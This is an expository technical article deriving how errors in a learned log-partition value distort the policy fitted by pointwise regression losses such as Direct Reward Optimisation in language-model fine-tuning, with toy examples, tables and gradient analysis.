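# How errors in a learned log-partition estimate distort the policy fitted by pointwise regression

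## The regression loss and the value it needs

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model by collecting responses, scoring each one, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score is called the reward. It can come from a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a second network that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks a mathematical answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the policy, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$.

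Some fine-tuning methods treat the task as regression. They take one scored response at a time, compute how much more or less probable it should become, and fit the policy to that target by squared error. Computing the target also requires the prompt's log-partition value, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real language model because it depends on every response the model could write. Some of these methods train a second network to predict the value, and if the prediction is wrong, the policy fits the wrong target.

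### The KL-regularised optimum

The regression starts from an objective that most fine-tuning methods share. It trades the average reward against a penalty for leaving a fixed starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log-ratio $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference does. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The KL strength $\tau$ ($\beta$ in many papers) sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference, so a small $\tau$ permits large departures. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,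 Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, put the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes

$$-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}\right]$$

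This would be a KL divergence (times $-\tau$) if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because it sums to

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

the partition function, and in general $Z(x)$ differs from one. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ repairs that and yields a proper distribution $\pi^*$. The objective is then

$$V^*(x)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad V^*(x)=\tau\log Z(x).$$

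The first term does not contain the policy at all. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-V^*(x)}{\tau}\right).$$

The optimum multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. $V^*$, the log-partition value, is the number that makes the results sum to one. A larger number would make the sum less than one and a smaller number would make it more than one, so exactly one value works for each prompt. $V^*$ is also the highest score that the objective can reach on that prompt, as the last rearrangement shows. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the value plays both roles in a setting with no reference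 model, where the penalty favours randomness in general.

$V^*$ lies between the reference model's average reward and the highest available reward, close to the average when $\tau$ is large and close to the maximum when $\tau$ is small. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward on a prompt does not change the optimal policy. Adding the constant raises $V^*$ by the same amount, so if the scorer gives high rewards to all responses to a prompt, $V^*$ is high even if the responses differ little in quality.

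A toy case with two responses makes all this easy to check by hand. Let the reference model give responses A and B probability 0.5 each, let their rewards be 1 and 0, and set $\tau=1$. Then

$$V^*=\log\big(0.5\,e^{1}+0.5\,e^{0}\big)=0.620,$$

and the optimal probabilities are $0.5\,e^{1-0.620}=0.731$ for A and $0.5\,e^{0-0.620}=0.269$ for B. The average reward under the reference is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, and 0.620 falls between them. With $\tau=0.1$ the log-partition value would be 0.931 and the policy would choose A almost always. With $\tau=10$ it would be 0.512, and A's probability would barely move, to 0.525.

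### From the optimum to a squared loss

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy and rearranging gives an equation that holds for every response separately:

$$r(x,y)-V^*(x)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, build a training method on it, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). They replace $\pi^*$ and $V^*$ by a trainable policy $\pi$ and a trainable value $V$, and penalise the squared gap between the two sides:

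$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\mu$ is the data policy, the distribution that produced the responses. Dividing the bracket by $\tau$ rescales the loss without moving its minimum, and makes it easier to see that the regression fits each response's log-ratio to the target $(r-V)/\tau$. In the toy case, the correct targets are 0.380 for A and −0.620 for B.

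The data for this loss are triples of a prompt, one response and one score. Richemond and colleagues chose this format because such data are cheap to collect. Paid raters usually supply comparisons between two responses, whereas ordinary users leave large numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks on single responses. The data policy $\mu$ can be an older model, a mixture of several models, or people. Computing the loss doesn't require its probabilities, because $\mu$ is used only to generate the samples.

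In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same squared loss to a mixed store of demonstrations, reference samples, and old and new rollouts. They note that a response's target does not depend on its source, but that the data policy still determines which responses are in the store, and the way training draws from the store determines how much each one counts.

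DRO's practical version trains two networks at once, a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a value network with parameters $\varphi$. Write $e$ for the residual, the quantity inside the square. The two gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \nabla_\varphi\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x)\big],$$

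and training moves each network against its own gradient. A positive residual means that the response earned more than the current value and log-ratio account for. The policy step then makes that response more probable, and the value step raises the value of the whole prompt. A negative residual reverses both.

The policy step is easier to follow in two parts, because $e$ contains both $r-V$ and $-\tau$ times the log-ratio. The first part raises responses whose reward exceeds the value and lowers the rest. The second pulls every log-ratio back towards zero, that is, towards the reference model. The value step has a simpler job. If the policy stood still, the value would settle, prompt by prompt, at the data average of the reward minus $\tau$ times the log-ratio. Since both networks respond to one and the same residual, though, whatever part of it the value network removes is no longer there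 for the policy to fit, and the reverse. (Richemond and colleagues also multiply the policy step by $1/\tau$, because they found that this trains better. The minimum stays where it is.)

### What the guarantee requires

DRO's Theorem 1 states that $(\pi^*,V^*)$ minimises this loss, and is its only minimiser if the data policy and the reference model can produce the same set of responses.

The first half is immediate. An average of squares cannot fall below zero, and at $(\pi^*,V^*)$ every residual is zero. For the second half, suppose some other pair $(\tilde\pi,\tilde V)$ also reaches zero. Then its residual vanishes on every response in the range of the data policy, so for each of those responses

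$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\tilde V(x)}{\tau}\right).$$

If these are all the possible responses, their probabilities must sum to one. Only $V^*$ satisfies this constraint, so $\tilde V=V^*$ and therefore $\tilde\pi=\pi^*$.

The proof uses normalisation only in its last step, which requires the sum to run over every possible response. If the data omit even one possible response, this step fails, because the probabilities of the remaining responses need only sum to less than one, and many values of $V$ permit that. In the toy case, suppose the data contain only response A. The loss is then zero whenever $V=1-\log\big(2\,\pi(A)\big)$. This holds for the correct policy, with $\pi(A)=0.731$ and $V=0.620$, but also for a policy that has not moved from the reference, with $\pi(A)=0.5$ and $V=1$, and for an overconfident one, with $\pi(A)=0.9$ and $V=0.412$.

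Real data are much closer to the second situation. Coverage, the share of the probability over possible responses that falls on responses in the data, can be complete in the theorem's sense when another language model wrote the responses, since such a model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. But a finite dataset has only a few responses per prompt, often one. If the value network could output a separate number for each prompt, it could fit every single-response prompt exactly and leave the policy with nothing to learn from them. In practice the network uses the same parameters for all prompts, which limits this, but the limit depends on how the network generalises, which Theorem 1 does not address. Richemond and colleagues remark that one can optimise policy and value independently and still reach the optimum. That is right for the loss averaged over a data policy with full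 coverage, but it gives much less assurance for a finite dataset of thumbs-up ratings.

### Why pairs of responses do without the value

Many well-known methods never meet this difficulty, because they train on two responses to the same prompt. Write the optimality equation for $y_1$ and for $y_2$ and subtract:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\tau\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

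$V^*$ depends only on the prompt, so it appears in both equations and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows this step explicitly. It starts with the squared loss for one response, which contains the partition function. Because that function is hard to approximate over a large space of outputs, *REBEL* instead regresses the difference in rewards between two responses. Direct Preference Optimization gets the same cancellation from a standard model of human choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

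In the toy case, the pair equation requires the log-ratios of A and B to differ by 1. The policy's probabilities also sum to one by construction, so they must be 0.731 and 0.269, and finding them doesn't require $V$. With response A alone, the single equation $1-V=\log\big(2\,\pi(A)\big)$ has two unknowns, $V$ and $\pi(A)$, so $V$ has to come from outside the equation.

Richemond and colleagues reach the same conclusion differently. If $V$ is set to the value that minimizes the loss for the current policy, the loss becomes half the variance, across responses to a prompt, of the reward minus $\tau$ times the log-ratio. Estimating this variance requires at least two responses to the same prompt.

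One reason not to always use pairs is that each prompt then needs at least two responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, add that a comparison discards information. When both responses in a pair are better than what the model currently writes, a relative loss can still lower the probability of one of them. They also argue that relative losses often lower the probability of both responses and let it shift to text outside the data, whereas a fixed target for each response gives the policy a definite level to fit. The argument has some force, but it assumes that this level, which $V$ sets, is right.

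Methods that use single responses differ mainly in how they obtain the log-partition value. DRO learns it with a second network. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) argues that this learned value can be unstable and that the policy and value networks depend tightly on each other, so it estimates the partition function from data instead.

Cheng and colleagues average over a batch of reference samples before training and freeze the result. Matrenok and colleagues replace the reward with its rank among reference responses, which gives the partition function a known formula. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a further variant that replaces the log-partition function with the mean reward.

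Whatever the source, the number in use will usually differ from the correct one. The offset error is the difference,

$$\delta(x)=V(x)-V^*(x),$$

so a positive $\delta$ is an overestimate and a negative $\delta$ an underestimate. It has the units of reward, and it is the same for every response to a given prompt. It may vary from prompt to prompt; an error that takes one value on all prompts is a shared offset. In the toy case, a value network that outputs 1 has $\delta=+0.380$, and the mean reward of 0.5 has $\delta=-0.120$.

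## How a wrong value shifts the target of every response

When the value network in the toy case outputs 1 instead of 0.620, the target for response A falls from 0.380 to 0 and the target for B falls from −0.620 to −1. Both fall by 0.380, because $V$ enters the target only by subtraction. Substituting $V=V^*+\delta$ gives the general rule:

$$\frac{r(x,y)-V(x)}{\tau}=\frac{r(x,y)-V^*(x)}{\tau}-\frac{\delta(x)}{\tau}$$

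An error of $\delta$ in the estimate shifts every target on the prompt by $-\delta/\tau$, so an overestimate lowers the targets and an underestimate raises them. The shift does not depend on the reward, so it is the same for the best and worst responses.

The difference between two targets on one prompt therefore stays at $(r_1-r_2)/\tau$, which is why Gao and colleagues can train on pairs without a value. A wrong value never makes a worse response's target higher than a better one's. It changes the level of all the targets together, and the level matters because the correct targets describe probabilities that sum to one. With a wrong value the sum is

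$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\tau}=e^{-\delta(x)/\tau}\sum_y\pi^*(y\mid x)=e^{-\delta(x)/\tau}.$$

With $V=1$, the target probabilities in the toy case are 0.5 and 0.184, which sum to 0.684. With $V=0.5$, the mean reward, they are 0.824 and 0.303, which sum to 1.128.

Those are mild cases, because $\tau=1$ is large compared with the rewards. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* points out that the mean reward can be much further from the log-partition value when $\tau$ is small. The paper traces the use of the mean in place of that value to the training of two large language models, Kimi K1.5 and K2. For example, suppose rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time. With $\tau=1$, the log-partition value is 0.159, the mean reward is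 0.1, and the targeted probabilities sum to 1.06. With $\tau=0.1$, the log-partition value is 0.770, the mean is still 0.1, and the targeted probabilities sum to about 811. No policy can meet all of those targets, so the fit has to compromise among them if the data cover every response, but not if the data contain only one response per prompt.

### One response among very many

Suppose that the data contain a single response to a prompt, and that the model could have written an enormous number of others. The policy can then reach the shifted target exactly. It changes the probability of this one response, the other responses absorb the difference, and the loss is zero. Compared with the correct optimum, the response's probability is off by the factor

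$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}=e^{-\delta(x)/\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, an overestimate of 0.1 gives the response 0.37 times its correct probability, and an underestimate of 0.1 gives it 2.7 times. With $\tau=0.01$, the same two errors give factors of about 0.00005 and 22,000. An error that looks small on the reward scale can have a large effect on the policy because the effect depends on $\delta/\tau$.

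These factors apply to whole responses. A response is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A shift of −1 in that sum, spread evenly over 200 tokens, multiplies each token's probability by 0.995. No single token looks wrong, so the error may be hard to notice by inspecting a few of the policy's predictions.

The policy can fit a target exactly only if the target probability is below one. Long responses easily meet this condition, since even a good one may have a probability far below one in a million, but very short responses may not meet it. For example, if the correct policy answers "Yes" with probability 0.6, an underestimate that multiplies this by 2.7 gives a target of 1.6, which the policy can only approach by moving towards certainty.

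The loss does not determine how the probabilities of responses outside the data change. If the correct probability of the observed response is one in a million, the underestimate raises it to 2.7 in a million, and the other responses together lose 1.7 in a million. The loss is the same whether excellent answers or gibberish lose that probability. The amount is trivial for one response, but a neural network cannot change one response in isolation, so which unseen responses gain and which lose depends on how the network generalises.

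Matrenok and colleagues saw a similar effect in training runs with a very small $\tau$, where most targets are negative even though the value is correct. They report that probability moved away from the training responses, with no explicit control over where it went. This often worked well. Their best chat results came from $\tau=0.0003$, and they think that lowering the probability of bad responses more than that of good ones implicitly raised the probability of even better ones. But they also saw models improve quickly and then degrade sharply, which they tentatively attribute to accumulated uncontrolled updates. An overestimated value also makes more targets negative, so I expect that where the probability goes would again depend on how the model generalises, although their experiments do not test this.

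### The value as a threshold

A response whose log-ratio reaches its target ends up more likely than under the reference if its reward exceeds $V$, and less likely if its reward is below $V$. If $V$ is too high, training therefore makes responses with rewards between the correct value $V^*$ and $V$ less likely than under the reference when it should make them more likely. If $V$ is too low, the reverse happens.

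Matrenok and colleagues interpret the log-partition term this way. Their reward is a response's rank among reference responses, so a reward of 0.77 means that the response scores at least as well as 77% of them. With $\tau=0.1$ the correct threshold is about 0.77, so training on samples from the reference should raise the probability of only the top 23%. That share falls to 5% with $\tau=0.01$ and 1% with $\tau=0.001$.

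Their measurements fit this reading. They trained on a dataset with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response for each prompt, with average ranks of about 0.91 and 0.45. With $\tau=0.1$, the average log-ratio became positive for chosen responses and negative for rejected ones. With $\tau$ between 0.0001 and 0.01, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both kinds of response became less likely.

On the same numbers, with $\tau=0.1$ and the correct threshold of 0.77, the average target is +1.4 for chosen responses and −3.2 for rejected ones. If $V$ were 0.95, an overestimate of 0.18, the averages would be −0.4 and −5.0, and both kinds of response would become less likely. Matrenok and colleagues observed the same pattern with a correct value and a smaller $\tau$, so a falling likelihood on good training responses is not enough to diagnose an overestimate. If $V$ were instead underestimated as the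 mean rank of 0.5, training would raise the likelihood of the top half of reference samples, including the 27% with ranks between 0.5 and 0.77 whose likelihood it should lower.

An overestimate lowers the target of every response. It cuts the gains of good responses but also pushes poor responses further below their reference probability, so it doesn't simply make training more cautious. The table below lists some targets for a prompt with $V^*=0.6$ and $\tau=0.1$. A target of zero means the response keeps its reference probability.

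| Reward | Target with the correct $V=0.6$ | Target with $V=0.7$ | Target with $V=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| 0.67 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| 0.62 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 0.52 | −0.8 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.30 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |

With $V=0.7$, the response scored 0.90 stays closer to the reference than it should, and the response scored 0.30 moves further away. With $V=0.5$, the reverse happens. The direction of the error depends on whether a response's reward is above or below the midpoint between the correct and wrong values. Under an overestimate, responses above the midpoint end up closer to their reference probability than they should, and those below it end up further away. With $V=0.7$ the midpoint is 0.65, so the response scored 0.67 has a target that is closer to zero than the correct one but has the wrong sign.

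An offset error therefore has a different effect from changing $\tau$. The total distance from the reference is also an unreliable sign of the error, because an overestimate can shrink the log-ratios in magnitude on a dataset of mostly good responses but enlarges them on a dataset of mostly bad ones.

### The extra term in the gradient

The shifted target describes where training ends up if the fit succeeds. The gradient describes how the error acts on each step before that. Write $e^*$ for the residual that the policy would have with the correct value. The actual residual is $e=e^*-\delta$, and inserting this into the policy gradient of the squared loss splits the gradient in two:

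$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^*\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\delta(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

The first part is the gradient that the correct value would give. The error adds the second part, which for each prompt is $\tau\delta$ times the average over the data of the gradient of the policy's log-probability.

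Cheng and colleagues derive the same term for their own loss, as part of a bound on the damage from estimating the partition function with a finite number of samples. There it is twice the error in the log of the partition function, times the same data average. That error equals $\delta/\tau$, and the loss used by Richemond and colleagues is $\tau^2/2$ times the loss of Cheng and colleagues, so the two expressions agree. (When Richemond and colleagues rescale the policy step by $1/\tau$, the weight on the extra term becomes $\delta$ alone.)

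Since training moves against the gradient, a positive $\delta$ lowers the likelihood of the data and a negative $\delta$ raises it, regardless of reward. A negative $\delta$ therefore has the same effect as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses by raising the likelihood of all of them. Cheng and colleagues note that developers usually filter out incorrect or low-scoring examples before fine-tuning for this reason. The regression is meant to learn from bad responses as well as good ones, so its data is unfiltered, and a value that is too low also trains the policy to imitate the bad responses.

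Suppose the policy in the toy case has one parameter, the log-odds of A over B, and starts at the reference, where both responses have probability 0.5. Suppose also that nine out of ten responses in the data are B, the bad one. With the correct value, a descent step raises the log-odds of A by 0.298 times the learning rate. With the mean reward of 0.5 as the value, the step raises them by 0.250 times the learning rate, because part of it now imitates B. With a value of −0.5, which is 1.12 too low, the step lowers them by 0.150 times the learning rate, because the push to imitate the data outweighs the contribution of the rewards.

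At the start of training, all log-ratios are zero and $e^*$ is $r-V^*$. The effect of the error then depends on the size of $\delta$ relative to the typical gap between rewards and the correct value, and $\tau$ does not affect that comparison. Later, $\tau$ determines how far the error can shift the policy. In the single-response case, the loss's pull towards the reference balances the extra push from the error once the log-ratio has moved by exactly $-\delta/\tau$. An overestimate therefore lowers the response's log-probability by a limited amount, though that amount can be very large when $\tau$ is small.

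All of this holds only if the average gradient over the data is nonzero, which it generally is unless the current policy produced the responses.

### Errors that all prompts share and errors that vary

The calculations so far concern a single prompt. Across a dataset, the consequences depend on whether $\delta$ is the same for every prompt.

Suppose two responses to different prompts both have a reward of 0.6, the correct values for their prompts are 0.4 and 0.8, and $\tau=0.1$. On the first prompt, the reference policy mostly produces worse answers than this one, so 0.6 is a good score and the target is +2. On the second prompt, 0.6 is a poor score and the target is −2. The correct policy makes the first response 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy does, and the second 0.14 times as likely.

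If we now use a constant value of 0.6 for both prompts, the offset errors are +0.2 and −0.2. These average to zero, but both targets also become zero, so the policy learns nothing from either response. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the unchanged reference model already fits both targets perfectly.

If the error were instead a shared +0.1, the values would be 0.5 and 0.9, and the targets would be +1 and −3. Both targets are too low, but they still differ by 4, and the good response still gains probability while the poor one loses it. A shared error preserves every comparison in the dataset, whereas a prompt-dependent error preserves only those between responses to the same prompt. Prompt-dependent errors therefore do the most harm when each prompt has a single response, because there are no such comparisons to preserve.

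The same contrast appears in the gradient. An error shared by all prompts pushes the policy uniformly towards the data or away from them. A constant value pushes it in opposite directions on different prompts. The constant is too high on prompts with a low $V^*$, where it lowers the likelihood of the responses, and too low on prompts with a high $V^*$, where it favours imitation. The policy can therefore learn from how easy the prompt was instead of how good the response was.

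Suppose the reward on mathematics problems is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\tau=0.1$, a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time has a log-partition value of 0.540, and one that it solves 90% of the time has a value of 0.989. A correct answer to the hard problem should become about 100 times as likely, and a correct answer to the easy one 1.11 times as likely. If a constant halfway between the two values is used for both problems, the target for either correct answer is a factor of 10.5. This removes most of the intended increase for the rare success and sets a large increase for an answer that was already common. Lowering $\tau$ doesn't remove the problem. For rewards of this kind, the gap between the two log-partition values shrinks roughly in proportion to $\tau$, so the gap between the correct targets, measured as log-probability ratios, approaches the logarithm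 of the ratio of the success rates, here about 4.5.

For a given policy, the constant that minimises the loss is the fitted value averaged over prompts, which is the data average of the reward minus $\tau$ times the log-ratio. Richemond and colleagues remark that this constant recovers the optimal policy if the fitted value at the optimum is the same for every prompt. Every residual is zero at the optimum, so the fitted value there is $V^*$, and the condition is that $V^*$ is the same for every prompt. The fitted value can be constant at the current policy even when this condition fails. In the two-prompt example, it is 0.6 on both prompts while the policy still equals the reference, although the correct values are 0.4 and 0.8.

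Few real datasets will satisfy this condition by accident, because prompts differ so much in difficulty. Richemond and colleagues criticise Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), another method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, for assuming that the partition function is constant across the prompts in a batch. Their own method also performed worse with a single value per batch. Rescaling the rewards over the whole dataset, as they do before training, does not help, because subtracting the dataset's average from every reward lowers every $V^*$ by the same amount and leaves the differences between prompts in place. Transforming the rewards within each prompt can help. With the rank rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, $V^*$ is the same for every prompt, at least if the original rewards are close to continuous. A constant is then the correct value, but for a changed reward and hence a different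 optimal policy.

### How shared weights spread an error

The calculations above treat the policy as if it could adjust each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an error on one prompt also changes the responses to others. To first order, a descent step with learning rate $\eta$ on prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of some response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ by an additional

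$$-\eta\,\tau\,\delta(x)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The dot product measures how well the weight changes that would make $y'$ more likely align with those that would make the data on $x$ more likely. If it is positive, an overestimate on $x$ also lowers the probability of $y'$. If it is negative, the overestimate raises that probability, and if it is zero, the overestimate has no effect on it.

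The formula is a standard expansion, but its sign and size in a real model have to be inferred. The product is probably positive for prompts of the same type whose answers share wording and format. If so, an overestimate on a few programming questions would make similar code less likely on other programming questions, including those whose own values are correct.

Matrenok and colleagues observed spillover between responses, though a wrong value did not cause it. In their run with $\tau=0.1$, the chosen responses first became less likely, even though their average target was positive, and later became more likely than under the reference policy. They attribute the early drop to generalisation from the rejected responses, which had larger gradients, before the model learned to tell the two kinds apart. If they are right, the gradients from some responses can temporarily move others away from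 their targets.

The effect on prompts very different from the training prompts may be small. Cheng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, using estimated values that are too low on average, and the models' scores in coding, instruction-following and science questions changed by about half a percentage point at most. This is mildly reassuring about unrelated tasks, but it is weak evidence about prompts similar to the training ones. Benchmark accuracy can also stay the same while the probabilities of individual responses change a lot.

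Because prompts share the policy's weights, random errors could do less damage than a shared error to what the policy learns in common across prompts. Suppose the data for 10,000 similar prompts all push the same weights in the same direction. If every prompt has an error of +0.1, the average push on those weights corresponds to an error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, they mostly cancel, and the average is typically around 0.001 in size. Random errors still distort what the policy learns about each prompt individually, so a policy that trains long enough to memorise single responses would lose much of this protection. Errors that follow difficulty, such as those from using one constant value for every prompt, don't cancel in this way, because similar prompts tend to be similarly hard and so have errors of the same sign.

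## What policy results when the probabilities must sum to one

A policy can meet the shifted target of a single observed response because the probabilities of the many unseen responses can change to keep the total at one. The toy case has only two responses, A and B, so this is impossible if both are in the data. Suppose the log-partition estimate is 0.5 too high, at 1.120 instead of 0.620. The target probabilities are then 0.443 for A and 0.163 for B, which sum to 0.607. The policy must assign the remaining 0.393 to A, B or both, so at least one response ends up above its target.

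Scaling both target probabilities up by the same factor until they summed to one would give the correct policy, 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B, and the error in the value would do no harm. But a different split has a lower squared loss. The loss measures errors in log-probability, and adding 0.01 to a large probability changes its logarithm less than adding 0.01 to a small one. The loss is therefore smallest when most of the surplus goes to A, which is already the more probable response. The best fit gives A 0.812 and B 0.188, with a loss of 0.097, compared with 0.125 for the correct policy.

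### Deriving the fitted policy

Richemond and colleagues describe the best fit for any fixed value in their Proposition 1. Take a single prompt, drop $x$ from the notation, and hold $V$ fixed. The fitted policy $\pi_V$ minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_y \mu(y)\,e(y)^2,\qquad e(y)=r(y)-V-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

subject to $\sum_y\pi(y)=1$. The data policy $\mu$ must give every response some probability.

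A Lagrange multiplier handles the constraint. Add $\lambda\big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\big)$ to the loss and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. Raising $\pi(y)$ lowers the residual $e(y)$ at the rate $\tau/\pi(y)$, so the condition for each response is

$$-\tau\,\frac{\mu(y)\,e(y)}{\pi(y)}+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu(y)\,e(y)=\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\,\pi(y).$$

Now sum over all responses. The right side becomes $\lambda/\tau$, because the probabilities sum to one. The left side becomes the data average of the residual. The fitted value $V^{\pi}$ is the data average of $r-\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the average residual is $V^{\pi}-V$. Call this difference $L$. Then $\lambda=\tau L$, each residual equals $L\,\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, and writing the residual out gives

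$$\tau\log\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=r(y)-V-\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\,L,\qquad L=V^{\pi_V}-V.$$

The last term is the amount by which each log-ratio misses its target, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor $L$ is the average miss over the data and is the same for every response to the prompt. The factor $\pi_V/\mu$ is the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as in the data misses its target by $2L$, and one that is half as likely misses by $L/2$. If all the target probabilities were scaled equally instead, every miss would be the same size.

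(Richemond and colleagues state the proposition as a proportionality, in which the lone $-V$ disappears into the normalising constant. The value still affects the policy through $L$.)

### The effective KL strength

The sign of $L$ follows from the sign of the offset error. The correct policy satisfies $\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=r-V^*$. Subtracting this from the equation for $\pi_V$ leaves

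$$\tau\log\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi^*(y)}=-\delta-\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\,L.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is positive. If $L$ were positive or zero, the right side would be negative for every response, so $\pi_V$ would be below $\pi^*$ everywhere. That is impossible because both sum to one. An overestimate therefore makes $L$ negative. By the same argument with the signs reversed, an underestimate makes $L$ positive.

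The equation also gives the size of $L$ when $\delta$ is small compared with $\tau$. To first order, the log-changes must average to zero under $\pi^*$, and so

$$L\approx-\frac{\delta}{C},\qquad C=\sum_y\pi^*(y)\,\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same average, with the reference model as the data policy, to measure how well a dataset covers a given policy. The average equals one if the data policy is the optimal policy and grows as the two policies become more different. If $C$ is very large, $L$ is close to zero. A response whose ratio $\pi^*/\mu$ is well below $C$ then shifts by nearly the full $-\delta/\tau$, as a single response among very many does.

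The effect on the shape of the policy comes from comparing responses. Take two responses with slightly different rewards and the same ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$, and differentiate the equation for $\pi_V$ with $V$ and $L$ fixed:

$$\frac{d\log(\pi_V/\pi_{\text{ref}})}{dr}=\frac{1}{\tau+L\,\pi_V/\mu}.$$

When the log-partition estimate is correct, $L$ is zero and the slope is $1/\tau$. The denominator $\tau+L\,\pi_V/\mu$ therefore acts as the KL strength. An underestimate makes the denominator larger than $\tau$, so the same difference in reward produces a smaller difference in log-probability and the policy is flatter than it should be. An overestimate makes the denominator smaller than $\tau$ and sharpens the policy.

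The match with a different $\tau$ isn't exact, because the effective $\tau$ varies from response to response. It changes most for responses that are much more probable under the policy than in the data, and stays close to the nominal $\tau$ for those whose probability has fallen almost to zero under the policy.

### The toy case in numbers

Let the data come from the reference model, so that $\mu$ gives A and B probability 0.5 each. The rewards are still 1 and 0, and $\tau=1$.

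| Value | Offset error | Sum of target probabilities | $\pi_V(A)$ | $L$ | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | −0.5 | 1.649 | 0.669 | +0.440 | 0.058 |
| 0.620 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1.120 | +0.5 | 0.607 | 0.812 | −0.373 | 0.210 |

The first-order condition makes the probabilities easy to check. It requires $\mu e/\pi$ to be the same for both responses. Since $\mu$ is 0.5 for each, the residual divided by the probability must be the same for A and B. With the value at 1.120 and probabilities of 0.8124 and 0.1876,

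$$\frac{1-1.120-\log(2\times0.8124)}{0.8124}=-0.745,\qquad \frac{0-1.120-\log(2\times0.1876)}{0.1876}=-0.745.$$

With the value at 0.120 and probabilities of 0.6688 and 0.3312, both sides equal 0.881. The small-error formula gives an $L$ of about ±0.41, close to the exact figures.

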